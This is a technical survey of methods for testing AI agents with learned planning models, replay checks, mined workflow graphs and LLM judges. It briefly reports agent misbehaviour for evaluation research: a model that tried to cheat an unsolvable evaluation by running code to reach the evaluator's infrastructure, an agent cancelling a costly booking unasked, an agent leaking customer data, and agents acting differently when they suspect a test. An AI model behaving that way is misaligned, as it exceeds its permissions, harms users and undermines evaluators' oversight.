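*Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents Delta, a system that builds its test oracle from the agent's recorded runs. Delta first runs an existing fuzzer for two hours to search for crashes and other outright failures, and records every run. It then trains a second agent, the challenger, on these recordings alone. For another two hours, it runs both agents from the same start states and reports a bug whenever the challenger earns a higher total reward.

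Delta chooses start states by making small random changes to earlier ones. It favours earlier start states that led to unfamiliar states, or from which the challenger did much better or the two agents took different paths.

This oracle fits the definition of a bug well because, in the deterministic environments that He and colleagues assume, a better run by the challenger from the same state proves that the agent could have done better. The challenger doesn't have to be the better agent overall. In Acrobot, where the task is to swing up a two-part pendulum, its average score was slightly lower than the tested agent's, but it exposed more bugs there than in any other environment.

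| Environment | Outright failures | Optimality bugs | Distinct bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 77 | 106 | 81 |
| MountainCar | 167 | 3,752 | 58 |
| Acrobot | 1,184 | 5,450 | 467 |
| Hopper | 154 | 1,739 | 1,649 |
| Walker2D | 252 | 1,543 | 1,508 |

Across the five environments, Delta found on average 50.2 per cent more optimality bugs than the baselines. The results are averages over five runs, with challengers trained by BCQ, the most effective of three training methods.

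The totals are hard to interpret, though. To count distinct bugs, He and colleagues divide the space of start states into a grid and count the cells that contain a bug. By that measure, MountainCar has 58 bugs rather than 3,752. The experiments also counted any difference in reward, however small. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot earns reward continuously for moving forward, two equally good agents will almost never get exactly the same total, so each would "beat" the other from many starts. Delta has a setting for the minimum difference, which a developer would probably want to raise.

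He and colleagues also suggest that if the challenger fails to beat the agent, the agent must be close to optimal. This does not follow, because the challenger has learned only from the agent's own runs. If those runs never include a better route, both may miss it.

### What a learned PDDL model would have to add

None of these experiments ran a generator that plans with a learned PDDL model, so they don't directly compare one with random walks, CASTLE, search-based testing or Delta. Comparisons among the existing methods are also incomplete. For example, Muškardin did not compare CASTLE with the search-based tester STARLA, because STARLA is designed to find as many failures as possible rather than to cover important situations, and STARLA's experiments define failure in Cartpole differently.

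A PDDL model would add little for most of the control problems above. Their states are short lists of numbers, and a small change to a valid start state usually gives another valid one. Starting the simulator from any of these states takes almost no computation. Learning preconditions and effects would require translating positions and speeds into facts, while a random number generator can produce the same test states without that work.

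Planning becomes more useful when states have structure. A program that randomly altered the records at a refund desk could easily produce an order refunded before it was placed. An agent's failure on such a record is no evidence of how it behaves in practice. Random walks avoid impossible states because they take only real actions, but they rarely complete a long sequence in which each step depends on the last. A planner can construct such a sequence. It also helps when testers can't reset the real system thousands of times, because it searches the model and needs the real system only to replay the finished plan and run the agent.

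The second advantage is that the plan can replace both the challenger that Delta has to train and the solvability tests that Steinmetz and colleagues wrote by hand, once the tester has replayed the plan successfully.

The experiments with ASNets suggest that planner-generated scenarios would raise the share of avoidable failures more in Floortile than in Satellite. In Satellite, steered walks already produced avoidable failures in 86 per cent of test states, so a planner would have to find more varied bugs to be useful. In Floortile, about 95 per cent of the failures found by steered walks were unavoidable, and with estimated distances the detour, loop and surface scores all did worse than plain walks. Using only scenarios with a working plan would exclude the unavoidable failures.

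Much of what such a comparison needs already exists. Steinmetz and colleagues have published their policies, problems and code, and Satellite and Floortile are among the AMLGym domains for which the error rates of model learners are known. A researcher could learn a model from a few traces, have a planner build the scenarios, replay each plan in the true model and run the ASNet on the scenarios whose plans pass. The baseline would be steered walks given the same total computing time, including the time spent learning the model. The comparison would count the separate regions of avoidable failures that each method finds.

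## Experiments on language-model agents

Language-model agents often work with structured records, such as customers, orders and permissions, so planned scenarios should be especially useful for testing them. But no published study appears to have learned a PDDL model from logs, used a classical planner to build scenarios from it and run a language-model agent on them. The closest study is *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026), in which a language model writes PDDL files from its first observations and revises them after seeing the result of a plan. The model seems to do this to complete a task rather than to test another agent.

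Each of the other experiments covers part of the method. In some, a planner or a PDDL checker validates the scenarios, but people or a language model wrote the action model. In others, a program learns a model from recorded behaviour, but no planner uses it.

### Scenarios checked by a planner

*Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can plan household tasks safely for a robot. Some scenarios contain a plainly harmful command, which the model should refuse. In others, the command is harmless but there is a hidden hazard. For example, the user wants a sandwich toasted, but it is in a flammable wrapper. The model should accept the command and plan to remove the wrapper first.

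GPT-4o wrote about 4,000 candidate scenarios, each consisting of an English instruction and a PDDL problem. A program checked that each scenario used only declared facts and actions, and that the planner Fast Downward could find a plan for it. The program repaired errors it had rules for and ran the planner again. Two annotators who knew PDDL reviewed the roughly 1,400 scenarios that passed and rejected any they disagreed on, which left 942.

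People discarded about a third of the scenarios that the planner had accepted, for reasons such as defying common sense or containing no hazard. A planner can't detect such faults. If the PDDL file lists "cold" as an effect of putting soup in the oven, the planner can find a plan for a scenario about cooling soup in the oven.

For the scenarios with a hidden hazard, each model also had to write a plan as a list of PDDL actions, which a program then executed symbolically. The best of 13 models, OpenAI's o1, produced a safe and complete plan in 44.75 per cent of cases. Its plans failed because of missing steps in 34 per cent of all cases and because of undefined actions or objects in another 12.25 per cent. The undefined actions and objects may reflect only difficulty with the notation.

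Twelve of the 13 models refused between 83 and 99 per cent of the harmful commands, and all 13 accepted every harmless one. Testing only refusals would have missed most of the problem. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents.

### Planning in advance and planning while acting

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) also used PDDL to judge every action, but showed the agents only English descriptions of the tasks. The 50 tasks covered five domains, including delivering packages, assigning web traffic to servers and placing hospital patients. Ten of the tasks have no solution, such as a delivery to a city that has lost its only truck.

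In the offline condition, a model returns a complete plan or declares the task unsolvable. In the online condition, it acts through tools that inspect or change the state. The run ends immediately if the model attempts an action whose preconditions don't hold.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that acting online is never harder than planning offline, given enough tool calls. The agent can make four inspection calls to get everything in the offline description, work out a plan as it would offline, carry it out and submit the result. This takes L + 5 calls for a plan of length L, and every successful offline plan in the experiment fitted within the online budget. If a model solves a task offline but fails it online, the offline plan is therefore the better run that a tester needs to confirm a bug.

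The experiment covered four models, with six prompting methods offline and three agent architectures online.

| | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,200 | 600 |
| Best success rate on solvable tasks | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Solvable-task runs with an impossible action | 46–64%, depending on the prompt | 66–68%, depending on the architecture |
| Unsolvable tasks recognised | 22 of 240 | 10 of 120 |

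GPT-4o achieved the best result in both conditions. Only 7.3 per cent of the online agents' actions followed a fresh query of the state, although their instructions advised them to query it when unsure. One architecture added a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed each proposed action. Impossible actions were about as common with the critic as without it, but 15 per cent of the runs on solvable tasks used up their budget, compared with 0.6 per cent without the critic.

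The agents also rarely gave up on unsolvable tasks. They recognised that a task was unsolvable in only 32 of 360 runs, and 13 of those runs were on a single task in which a robot could never pick anything up. They declared a solvable task impossible once in 1,440 runs. A test set without unsolvable tasks would not have revealed the agents' failure to recognise them.

Impossible tasks should be deliberate, though. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a cyber evaluation that a configuration error had made unsolvable. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an external service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. It did no damage. Replaying a known solution beforehand would have exposed the error.

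Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues deliberately chose models without long reasoning, from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families, so the success rates are out of date. They ran each configuration once per task. Their rule that ends a run at the first impossible action is stricter than most software, which returns an error and lets the agent try again. At a refund desk, that rule would count a rejected request as a failure even if the agent then corrected it.

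### Putting a symbolic scenario into words

A planner outputs symbols, but the agent needs instructions, messages and database records. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had GPT-5 translate each PDDL domain, and then each task, into prose. The prose kept the exact names of objects and actions so that a program could read the agent's plans, and people compared it with the PDDL files. In the three well-known domains, the researchers replaced the objects' names with random strings to make it harder for models to recall published solutions.

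A translation error can spoil a valid scenario. Suppose refunds above 100 euros require a manager's approval, but the prose given to the agent omits this rule. The planner's plan includes the approval step, so it works when the tester replays it. The agent skips the step, and the tester wrongly blames it for breaking a rule it was never given.

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, counted defects of this kind in tests that a language model had built. ProbeAgent takes benchmark tasks that an agent fails and builds new executable tasks from them. It first checks that a reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails. In 1,451 rounds of construction, this check rejected 349 candidates. A separate reviewing agent then compared the instructions with the environment and the checker, and rejected another 638 candidates that had passed the first check. Its most common findings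 were these, with some rounds having several:

| Defect | Rounds |
|---|---|
| A shortcut earned a pass without the intended work | 565 |
| The checker did not evaluate the requested outcome | 323 |
| The checker imposed a requirement that the instructions did not state | 255 |
| The instructions omitted a rule needed for the solution | 220 |

The reviewer was a language model, so some of these findings may be mistaken. They still matter for planner-made tests, because replaying a planner's plan is the same kind of check as running a reference solution and can miss the same defects.

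Planning can help with two of them. The tester can look for shortcuts, as in the castle game, by planning without the intended step. To look for omitted rules, the tester can give only the prose to a model-writing agent such as PDDLCoder and compare its PDDL with the original. If the new version allows a 200-euro refund without approval, the prose may have left out the approval rule, or the agent may have misread the prose, so a person should check the difference.

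### Mining a graph by talking to the agent

*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) started with only a chat window, without the task description used in the experiments above. Its system, AgentEval, looks for workflow boundaries, the points where a customer-service agent must check something before it proceeds.

1. A language model plays the customer in 12 conversations of up to six turns each (16 of up to ten for a more complex banking agent). It first asks what the agent can do, completes some ordinary requests and repeats one. After that it explores whatever the earlier conversations covered poorly.
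2. A language model labels every reply with an activity, such as "request confirmation", and every customer message with an action, such as "provide booking number". Differently worded replies with the same function get the same label.
3. A program turns each activity into a node of a graph. It draws an edge from one activity to another if the second ever directly followed the first, and records the customer's action on the edge.
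4. For each node, a language model writes tests that lead the conversation there and then change one thing. For example, the customer might answer "yes" before the agent has asked for confirmation.
5. Another model conducts each test in a fresh session, and a judge reads the conversation and returns pass, fail or inconclusive.

Lin and colleagues tried AgentEval on four agents from τ³-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and compared it with three simpler ways of generating tests. They used up to 50 boundary tests per agent and five repetitions. An auditor, a language model with access to the agents' source code, counted how many different boundaries the valid tests covered. The last column shows the number of faults that people confirmed, summed from the published averages for the four agents.

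| Method | Distinct boundaries per agent | Runs with a confirmed fault, per repetition |
|---|---|---|
| AgentEval, with a target node for each test | 38.8–46.0 | 8.6 |
| Graph only summarised in the prompt | 35.6–41.0 | 4.2 |
| Conversations only, without a graph | 36.2–39.0 | 6.4 |
| Conversations, with a random turn as the target | 28.0–36.2 | 7.8 |

Summarising the graph in the prompt, without assigning target nodes, lowered the count by 2.0 to 7.0 boundaries, depending on the agent. Leaving out the graph lowered it by 0.6 to 9.6. For the telecom agent, these differences are smaller than the variation between repetitions, so they may be due to chance.

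The table also shows that covering more boundaries does not necessarily reveal many more faults. Tests aimed at random turns covered the fewest boundaries but exposed almost as many faulty runs as AgentEval, though the numbers are too small to rank the methods. The faults could be serious. When a customer asked to cancel an $8,872 booking, the airline agent cancelled it immediately without asking for confirmation, and the customer withdrew the request in the next turn.

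A graph built from pairs of successive activities can contain routes that no conversation could follow. For example, when one customer asks to cancel, the agent might look up the booking and then request confirmation. When another asks to change a flight, the agent might look up the booking and then quote a price. Both conversations pass through "look up booking", so the graph contains a route from the cancellation request to the price quote. AgentEval limits this problem by tying each test to recorded conversations. A planner that combined the edges freely would need a replay check to catch such routes.

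### Learning from recorded runs

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) learns models from an agent's existing logs. A language model sorts the raw actions and observations into categories, and an automata-learning algorithm merges points in the runs that continue in similar ways, much as CASTLE did for Lunar Lander. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each transition.

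For each of 12 security-testing tasks, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues learned a chain from 20 runs. In the chain for one task, the agent acted immediately on the decisive finding only 30 per cent of the time and otherwise kept exploring. A smaller model succeeded in 17 of 60 runs when given the best type of hint drawn from the chains, and in 3 of 60 without hints. ATLAS doesn't generate tests, but a tester could use such a chain to find loops and rarely taken branches worth testing.

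*Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (Sharma, Mittal and Hu, 2026) describes a method developed at Microsoft that learns from 2 to 10 successful runs and then judges new ones. It merges equivalent screens into one graph and finds the screens that every route to the end passes through. For example, if an agent opens a code editor and searches for some text, the search dialog appears in every run and becomes a required milestone, while a loading screen that appears in only some runs is treated as optional. A new run passes if it contains all the milestones in order and ends on the right screen.

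With three training runs, the method correctly judged all 25 test runs, 14 of which were failures. It was worse at finding the cause, correctly attributing 8 of 11 product bugs and 1 of 3 agent errors. The sample is small, and all the product bugs came from one missing extension.

Three runs are also too few to separate required steps from common ones. If 80 per cent of correct runs include an optional step, the probability that all three training runs include it is 0.8³, or 51 per cent. With ten training runs, the probability falls to 11 per cent. If all the training runs included the step, the method would mark as failed any correct run that leaves it out.

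The method also ignores what happens between milestones, because it has to tolerate harmless variation. An agent that deletes a file on its way to the search results can therefore pass. To catch this, the tester would need a separate rule that forbids the deletion.

### A model of the agent and a model of its environment

The PDDL models in earlier sections describe an environment: which actions it allows and what they change, no matter who acts. A Markov chain like those in ATLAS describes an agent in its environment. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s, and T(t | s, a) the probability that the environment then moves to state t. If the states contain everything relevant, the chain's transition probabilities are

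P(t | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · T(t | s, a).

The sum doesn't show which of its two factors is responsible for a missing transition. Suppose an agent at the refund desk has verified every customer before paying a refund. The chain then has no transition that skips verification, either because the software prevents skipping it or because the agent has never tried to.

The same ambiguity affects a PDDL model learned from that agent's logs. SAM would keep "verified" as a precondition, which would rule out any scenario that tests whether the agent skips the check. A tester should therefore learn the environment model from as many sources as possible, including human staff, earlier versions of the agent and rejected requests. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues note that a variant of their algorithm can learn how the environment responds to each action, which would separate the two factors.

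The two kinds of model answer different questions:

| Tester's question | Model of the environment | Model of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Can the task be solved from this state? | yes, if the model is correct | no |
| Was the agent's failure avoidable? | yes, once a plan has worked in replay | no |
| Where does the agent hesitate, loop or vary? | no | yes |
| Has an update changed the agent's habits? | no | yes, after learning a second model |
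| Does the model still apply to a different agent? | yes | no |

AgentEval's graph is a special case because the tester acts as the customer, which makes the agent part of the environment. The graph shows how the agent responds to each kind of message. If the graph were translated into planning actions, a planner could choose customer messages that lead to a particular point in the conversation, but this would not show what the agent should do there.

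Lin and colleagues also point out that a model mined from the system under test cannot be used to judge whether that system is correct. If an agent always cancelled bookings without asking, its graph would show this as the normal workflow. AgentEval's functional tests have a related weakness. They repeat workflows that succeeded during exploration and check that the agent states the same prices as before, so an initial error becomes part of the test.

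### Random behaviour and repeated runs

Language-model agents can behave differently when the same test is repeated, sometimes even with the sampling temperature set to zero. If a plan is certain to work and the agent fails with probability p, the best achievable success rate is 1 and the agent's is 1 − p, so the gap that defines a bug is p.

A single run is therefore a weak test. An agent that fails one time in ten has only a 27 per cent chance of failing at least once in three runs, and it takes 29 runs to raise that chance to 95 per cent. Comparing agents also takes many runs. When Huang and colleagues gave each configuration the same 18 trials, the agent using Kimi K3 failed 4, or 22 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 9 to 45 per cent.

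Repeating one scenario shows how often the agent fails there, but not whether the failure depends on its details. ProbeAgent tests this with sibling tasks, which keep the suspected cause but change the setting. For example, if an agent analysed a spreadsheet but never saved the report, a sibling might ask it to query a database and save the answer in another format. An error counts as a recurring behaviour of the agent if at least three siblings were tested and it appears in at least two thirds of them.

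ProbeAgent ran sibling tests for 119 proposed explanations of failures, and 94 had enough siblings for a verdict. Only 20 met the criterion for recurring behaviour, and 48 did not recur at all. Many explanations that a language model derived from one failed run were therefore wrong or too specific to that task.

Even the 20 counted as "recurring" may include mistakes that the agent usually avoids, because an error counts for a sibling if it occurs in any of that sibling's runs. Suppose an agent makes a certain mistake in 30 per cent of runs. With three runs per sibling, the mistake has a 66 per cent chance (1 − 0.7³) of appearing at least once in a given sibling, and a 73 per cent chance of appearing in at least two of three siblings.

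Random variation also complicates Wu and colleagues' metamorphic tests of household agents. They compared the number of steps in pairs of successful runs by four trained navigation policies. For the second run, they added a detour, replaced one action, narrowed the camera's view or changed the scenery. On average, the second run was shorter in 31.9 per cent of the tests. In one case, an agent looking for a bed took 149 steps in the original room and 44 after the lighting changed.

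The lighting may not have caused the shorter run. If an agent's route lengths varied only by chance, its second run would be shorter about half the time. The four agents' second runs were shorter in 34 to 41 per cent of the scenery tests. To measure the effect of the lighting, the tester would also have to repeat the original task unchanged and see how much the number of steps varies.

### Language models as judges

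When a judge reads only the conversation, its verdicts need checking. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the judge and the auditor agreed that an agent had committed a fault in 150 test runs, but people who compared these runs with the agents' tool calls and policies confirmed only 86 faults. The auditor accepted many false alarms even though it had access to the source code and the database.

By a rough calculation from the published averages, the judge failed just under 120 valid boundary-test runs in total, and 43 of these, a little over one in three, contained a confirmed fault. The reported false-alarm rates for boundary tests, 3 to 7 per cent, look much better because they are shares of the runs in which the auditor thought the agent had behaved correctly, which was nearly all of them.

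The judge also misses faults. Lin and colleagues edited 89 correct conversations so that each contained a wrong value or a skipped check, and the judge caught 74 on average. They also planted bugs in the agents' tools, and the tests exposed 17 of 29. Sometimes the agent worked out the right value despite the faulty tool. If a tool records the wrong refund amount, the conversation may not show the error.

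A scenario with a symbolic goal avoids part of this problem, because a program can compare the final database with the goal and check every action against the rules. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues judged all their runs this way, without a language model. This check covers only recorded facts, though. In one of AgentEval's tests, a retail agent correctly refused to give a customer access to somebody else's order, but revealed the owner's user ID, city and postcode while refusing. The order database would still have been correct, so detecting this kind of failure requires reading the messages.

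### Agents that recognise a test

All these methods assume that an agent behaves in a test as it would in real use, which is false if the agent recognises the test and acts more carefully as a result. A tester can check the agent's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but this may become less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

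If an agent suspects a test in 90 of 100 scenarios, only the other ten show how it behaves without that suspicion, though the suspicion may not change its behaviour.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested weakens passing results more than failing ones, since that suspicion may be why it followed every rule. If the agent fails a task where a replayed plan succeeded, the task was still solvable.

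Planner-made scenarios could be easy to recognise as tests. The planner needs only a few facts, so a careless translation might give the agent a database with one customer, one order and one obviously relevant rule. Random object names such as "air_4f77ec" also look artificial. A more realistic scenario would start from an anonymised copy of a real system state and change only what the test requires. If the action model was learned from production logs, such states are already available.

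To help detect the problem, a tester could learn one Markov chain from the agent's test runs and another from comparable production runs, then compare their transition probabilities. If the agent looks up the refund policy in 90 per cent of the test runs but only 60 per cent of the production runs, the test results probably overstate how carefully it works.

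## What errors in the learned model do to the tests

A planner relies entirely on its action model for information about the system. If the model is wrong, the planner may build an invalid scenario, meaning one whose plan does not work in the real system. It may also fail to build a scenario that would have exposed a fault. An oracle that relies on the model may report a failure when the agent did as well as possible.

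### One error at a time

A precondition missing from the learned model can lead to invalid scenarios and to testers wrongly blaming the agent. Suppose the refund desk requires a manager's approval for refunds above 100 euros, but the model lacks this precondition. For a 200-euro refund, the planner returns a one-step plan, which the software rejects. If the agent has no way to reach a manager, it fails too, and a tester who trusts the plan blames the agent. If the agent does get approval, the tester may still blame it for taking a step that isn't in the plan.

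A few such omissions can spoil a whole test set. *AMLSI* (Grand, Pellier and Fiorino, 2020) reports results for an older learner, LSO-NIO, on seven planning domains with complete and noise-free observations. In five of them, the planner found a plan for every test problem, but none of the plans worked, even though the learned models were wrong about only 4 to 11 per cent of the possible preconditions and effects. LSO-NIO had far less training data than in its original evaluation, but a tester may also have little.

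An extra precondition in the learned model makes the planner find fewer plans, so some scenarios never appear and the tester misses failures. It can also make a solvable task look unsolvable. The tester then expects the agent to stop, so an agent that gives up too early passes, and one that finishes the task seems to have cheated.

The harm from a missing effect depends on how the tester uses the model. In the earlier example, the model omits that a refund closes the support ticket. An oracle that uses this model will flag correct refunds. A planner that uses it can produce a plan that pays the refund and then replies in the ticket, which will fail at the second step because the ticket is already closed. If the goal is a closed ticket, the planner won't find plans that reach it through a refund.

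*Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning* (Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues, 2026) describes a wrong effect learned in a Minecraft crafting task. Crafting sticks adds four to the player's stock, but in the training runs the player always started with none, so the program learned that crafting sets the stock to four. If an agent has two sticks and crafts once, it correctly ends up with six, but an oracle using the learned effect would check for four. The safe model learned from the same runs contains the same wrong effect. It does no harm there because the model allows crafting only when the stock is zero, and adding four to zero gives the same result as setting the stock to four.

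If the learned model lacks a predicate, such as the age of an order, the planner cannot detect the errors this causes. The model may not distinguish an order from last week from one from last year, although the desk refunds only the first, so any scenario about such an order may be valid or invalid.

The tester can sometimes detect the omission from the log. In *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, Aineto and Scala keep track of all the models that fit the log. Suppose the desk accepted one refund and rejected another, and the recorded facts were the same in both cases. No list of preconditions over those facts can fit both outcomes, so no model remains. The tester then knows that either the log contains an error or the real rule cannot be expressed in the model's terms. If nobody ever tried to refund an old order, the tester gets no such warning.

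Randomness causes false bug reports even when the plan is good. If each step of a ten-step plan works 95 per cent of the time, the whole plan works about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). An agent that follows it perfectly still fails in about four runs out of ten, and a tester with a deterministic model would count each of those failures as a bug.

Juba and Stern (2022), in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, prove a weaker guarantee for random systems. They assume that the parts of the state change independently. Given enough traces, their algorithm learns a probabilistic model whose best policies succeed almost as often as the policies that produced the traces, or more often. The guarantee concerns success rates over many problems. If the logged staff completed 90 per cent of requests and an agent completes 70 per cent of similar ones,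 the agent could do better, but this doesn't show that any particular failure was its fault.

### What replay removes

Suppose a planner builds 100 scenarios from a learned model, and 20 of them have no solution in the real system. The agent fails those 20, as any agent would, and 12 of the other 80. The tester records 32 failures, but only 12 of them (37.5 per cent) come from faults in the agent.

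The proportion gets worse as agents improve. If a newer agent fails only 2 of the 80 solvable scenarios, the tester records 22 failures, of which 9 per cent are real. The recorded failures have fallen by about a third, while the avoidable ones have fallen by five sixths. In general, if a share u of the scenarios is unsolvable and the agent fails a share f of the rest, the share of recorded failures that are real is

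(1 − u) · f / (u + (1 − u) · f).

Replay means running the planner's own plan in the real system, or in a copy of it, before the agent attempts the scenario. In this example, replay removes the 20 unsolvable scenarios, and the tester correctly finds that the agent fails 12 of the remaining 80, or 15 per cent.

Its effect on the other errors varies:

| Error in the model | Main harm | What replaying the plan does |
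|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | invalid scenarios, false accusations | exposes any plan that depends on the error |
| Extra precondition | missed failures | nothing, because there is no plan to replay |
| Missing or wrong effect | all three, depending on its use | exposes the error if it affects the plan |
| Missing predicate | all three | works if the hidden fact is the same in both runs |
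| Randomness | false accusations | estimates the plan's success rate, if repeated |
| Change since logging | depends on the change | exposes lost abilities but not new ones |

To run the plan and the agent from the same start state, a tester needs a system that can be reset. For a refund desk, this is usually a copy of the software with a test database and no connection to a bank. The copy must have the same rules as the real system, and the program that replays the plan must have the same permissions as the agent. If the plan succeeds only with administrator access, that doesn't show that the agent could have solved the task.

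Hidden facts must also be the same in both runs. Suppose the desk refuses refunds after thirty days. If the tester replays a plan on day 29, it will work, but an agent that tries the same steps on day 31 will fail, so the tester has to reset the clock along with the database.

The system also has to be nearly deterministic, or the tester has to replay each plan many times. Even if a plan succeeds in all 20 replays, the tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it works at least 86 per cent of the time, so an agent that fails one run in ten may be doing as well as the plan.

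A failed replay shows that this plan doesn't work, but another plan might, so discarding the scenario can remove a fair test. Suppose all 20 discarded scenarios were refunds above 100 euros, because the model lacked the approval rule. The remaining 80 contain no refunds that large, so the 15 per cent failure rate doesn't cover such refunds. A better response is to add the rejected step to the log, learn the model again and ask for a new plan.

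### Verdicts that survive a wrong model

Errors in the model no longer matter once a plan has worked in replay. The plan shows that the task has a solution, and its cost is an upper bound on the best possible cost. If the agent did worse from the same start state, the tester has confirmed a bug.

A plan from a safe model is valid even without a replay, provided the log meets the assumptions in the safety proof. The real system allows everything that a safe model allows, so the cheapest plan in the model is also available in the real system and cannot cost less than the true optimum. The permissive model gives a bound in the other direction, because it allows everything the real system does. Write V_safe(s) and V_perm(s) for the cost of the cheapest plan from state s in each model. Then

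V_perm(s) ≤ V\*(s) ≤ V_safe(s).

If an agent's run costs more than V_safe(s), the state is a bug. If it costs exactly V_perm(s), the agent did as well as possible. If the cost falls between the two, the tester can't tell from the log whether the state is a bug. Any plan from the safe model that costs less than the agent's run is enough to show a bug. To show that the agent did as well as possible, the tester needs the lowest-cost plan in the permissive model or a proven lower bound on its cost.

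The table extends this reasoning to other verdicts. "Valid" means valid under the same assumptions about the log.

| Verdict | Safe model | Permissive model | Other learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task has a solution | valid | needs replay | needs replay |
| The agent's run cost too much | valid | needs replay | needs replay |
| The task has no solution, or no shortcut exists | may be wrong | valid | may be wrong |
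| The agent's run was optimal | may be wrong | valid | may be wrong |
| One state is easier than another by some amount | may be wrong | may be wrong | may be wrong |

The castle game from the section on case reports shows how a "no shortcut" result can be true of the model but false of the game. Suppose players can climb the wall, but everyone in the log bought the key. A safe model has no way over the wall, so the planner searches the whole model and correctly reports that every route in it includes buying the key. A designer who takes this as a fact about the game will leave the shortcut in. The permissive model avoids this mistake only if its list of actions includes climbing, and the tester may have to take that list from the game's code.

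A missing precondition can also make a good agent look wasteful. For example, an agent that must get through a locked door might spend five steps fetching the key and three more reaching the goal, with no shorter route available. Everyone who opened the door in the log was carrying the key, but the learner is biased toward short lists of preconditions and left the key out. The planner therefore returns a three-step plan straight through the door, and the tester reports a gap of five steps. Steinmetz and colleagues warn that when a supposed upper bound can lie below the true optimum, the calculated gap can be arbitrarily larger than the real one. Replaying the plan would reveal the error, because the plan would fail at the locked door.

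A dominance function makes the same mistake harder to find. Let s be the state in which the agent holds the key, and t the same state without it. In the faulty model the key is irrelevant, so the program calculates that t is no harder than s and sets D(s, t) = 0. The agent needs three steps from s and eight from t. Since 3 − 8 is less than 0, the oracle flags t as a bug, although the agent's runs are optimal from both states. With the correct value, D(s, t) = −5, the oracle would not have flagged t.

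This oracle never produces the better plan, so the tester has no plan to replay. When the model is learned, the tester should treat the flag as a hint, ask the planner for a plan of fewer than eight steps and replay it. The difference between the two bounds, V_perm(s) − V_safe(t), is a valid dominance function, but Steinmetz and colleagues proved that bounding each state separately adds nothing to the upper bound on t alone.

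Testers rely least on the learned model when they check for rule violations. Suppose a company forbids refunds to unverified customers, and the test database shows that the agent refunded one. To conclude that the agent broke the rule, the tester needs to know only that the agent could have refused.

### When a habit looks like a rule

The extra preconditions that matter most to a tester come from users' habits. If every refund in a log went to a verified customer, as with the refund agent in the previous section, you can't tell from the log whether the software requires verification or its users are just careful. SAM keeps "verified" as a precondition in both cases.

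Suppose a tester wants to know whether the agent will refund an impostor, and asks the planner for a state in which an unverified customer has received a refund. The planner reports that no such state is reachable. The tester may conclude that the software prevents this failure and never run the agent on that case.

SAM is working as designed here. A safe model leaves out actions that the log has not shown to work, which is right for controlling a robot or a payment system. But someone looking for failures often wants to know about those actions.

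A longer log helps only if staff sometimes break the habit. If they refund an unverified customer once in every 1,000 refunds on average, a log of 1,000 refunds still has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such case. If they never do it, the precondition will stay in the model however long the log is. A single such refund is enough to remove it, so logs from a badly run desk can produce a more useful model for testing than logs from a well-run one.

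A rejected request can show that a rule is real, but only if the software itself rejected it. If a customer asks for a refund and the agent refuses, the request never reaches the refund software. A tester who records this as a failed refund would mistake the agent's caution for a rule in the software. The software's source code or documentation, if available to the tester, may also show whether the rule is real.

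### Planning with the permissive model

The permissive model includes the missing scenario because it allows every action that the log has not ruled out. But a log that contains only successes rules out nothing, so the model has no preconditions, and a planner can generate a scenario that refunds the same order ten times.

Each rejected action narrows the permissive model. Suppose SAM has reduced the candidate preconditions for a refund to "verified" and "not refunded", and the software then rejects a refund to an unverified customer whose order was already refunded. At least one of these must be a real precondition, but the log doesn't show which. The permissive model now allows a refund if the customer is verified *or* the order has not been refunded, so a planner can still include a refund to an unverified customer whose order has not been refunded.

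If the software rejects that too, "verified" must be a real precondition, as in the first section. A third attempt, a second refund to a verified customer, shows whether "not refunded" is also one. The safe and permissive preconditions are then the same. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* proves that these must be the true preconditions if the model's language can express the real rule.

The permissive model also has to allow every effect that fits the log, so it gives actions several possible outcomes. For example, the two logged refunds in the first section don't rule out that a refund makes a customer verified. The planner could then propose refunding customers to verify them. A planner that always picks the most convenient outcome will produce many absurd scenarios like this.

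Aineto and Scala compared the two models in four planning domains. A planner's solutions to 20 problems per domain gave between 64 and 169 distinct successful transitions, and random attempts along the way gave between 166 and 903 failures. They learned both models from half of these and tested how well each separated successes from failures in the other half. The permissive model was generally better after a few examples, and the safe model was better after more.

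Mordoch and colleagues' system, NOAM, also maintains a safe model and a more optimistic one, and they tested a planner with each. The table gives results for four of the nine domains and the average over all nine. Recall is the share of possible actions that a model allows. An invalid plan contains a step that the real domain rejects.

| Domain | Recall, safe | Recall, optimistic | Solved, safe | Solved, optimistic | Invalid plans, optimistic |
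|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverlog | 0.52 | 1.00 | 53% | 100% | 0% |
| Satellite | 0.07 | 0.97 | 24% | 71% | 2% |
| Sailing | 0.73 | 0.95 | 71% | 63% | 17% |
| Pogo | 0.36 | 0.93 | 81% | 24% | 76% |
| Mean of nine | 0.45 | 0.96 | 71% | 80% | 12% |

No plan from the safe model contained an impossible step, though in Farmland 4 per cent of the plans missed a numeric goal because of rounding. In Pogo, another Minecraft task, the optimistic model's precision was 1.00 to two decimal places, yet 76 per cent of the test problems led to an invalid plan. The planner's search often reached errors in the model that the test states rarely exposed. Without replay, most tests from that model would be useless.

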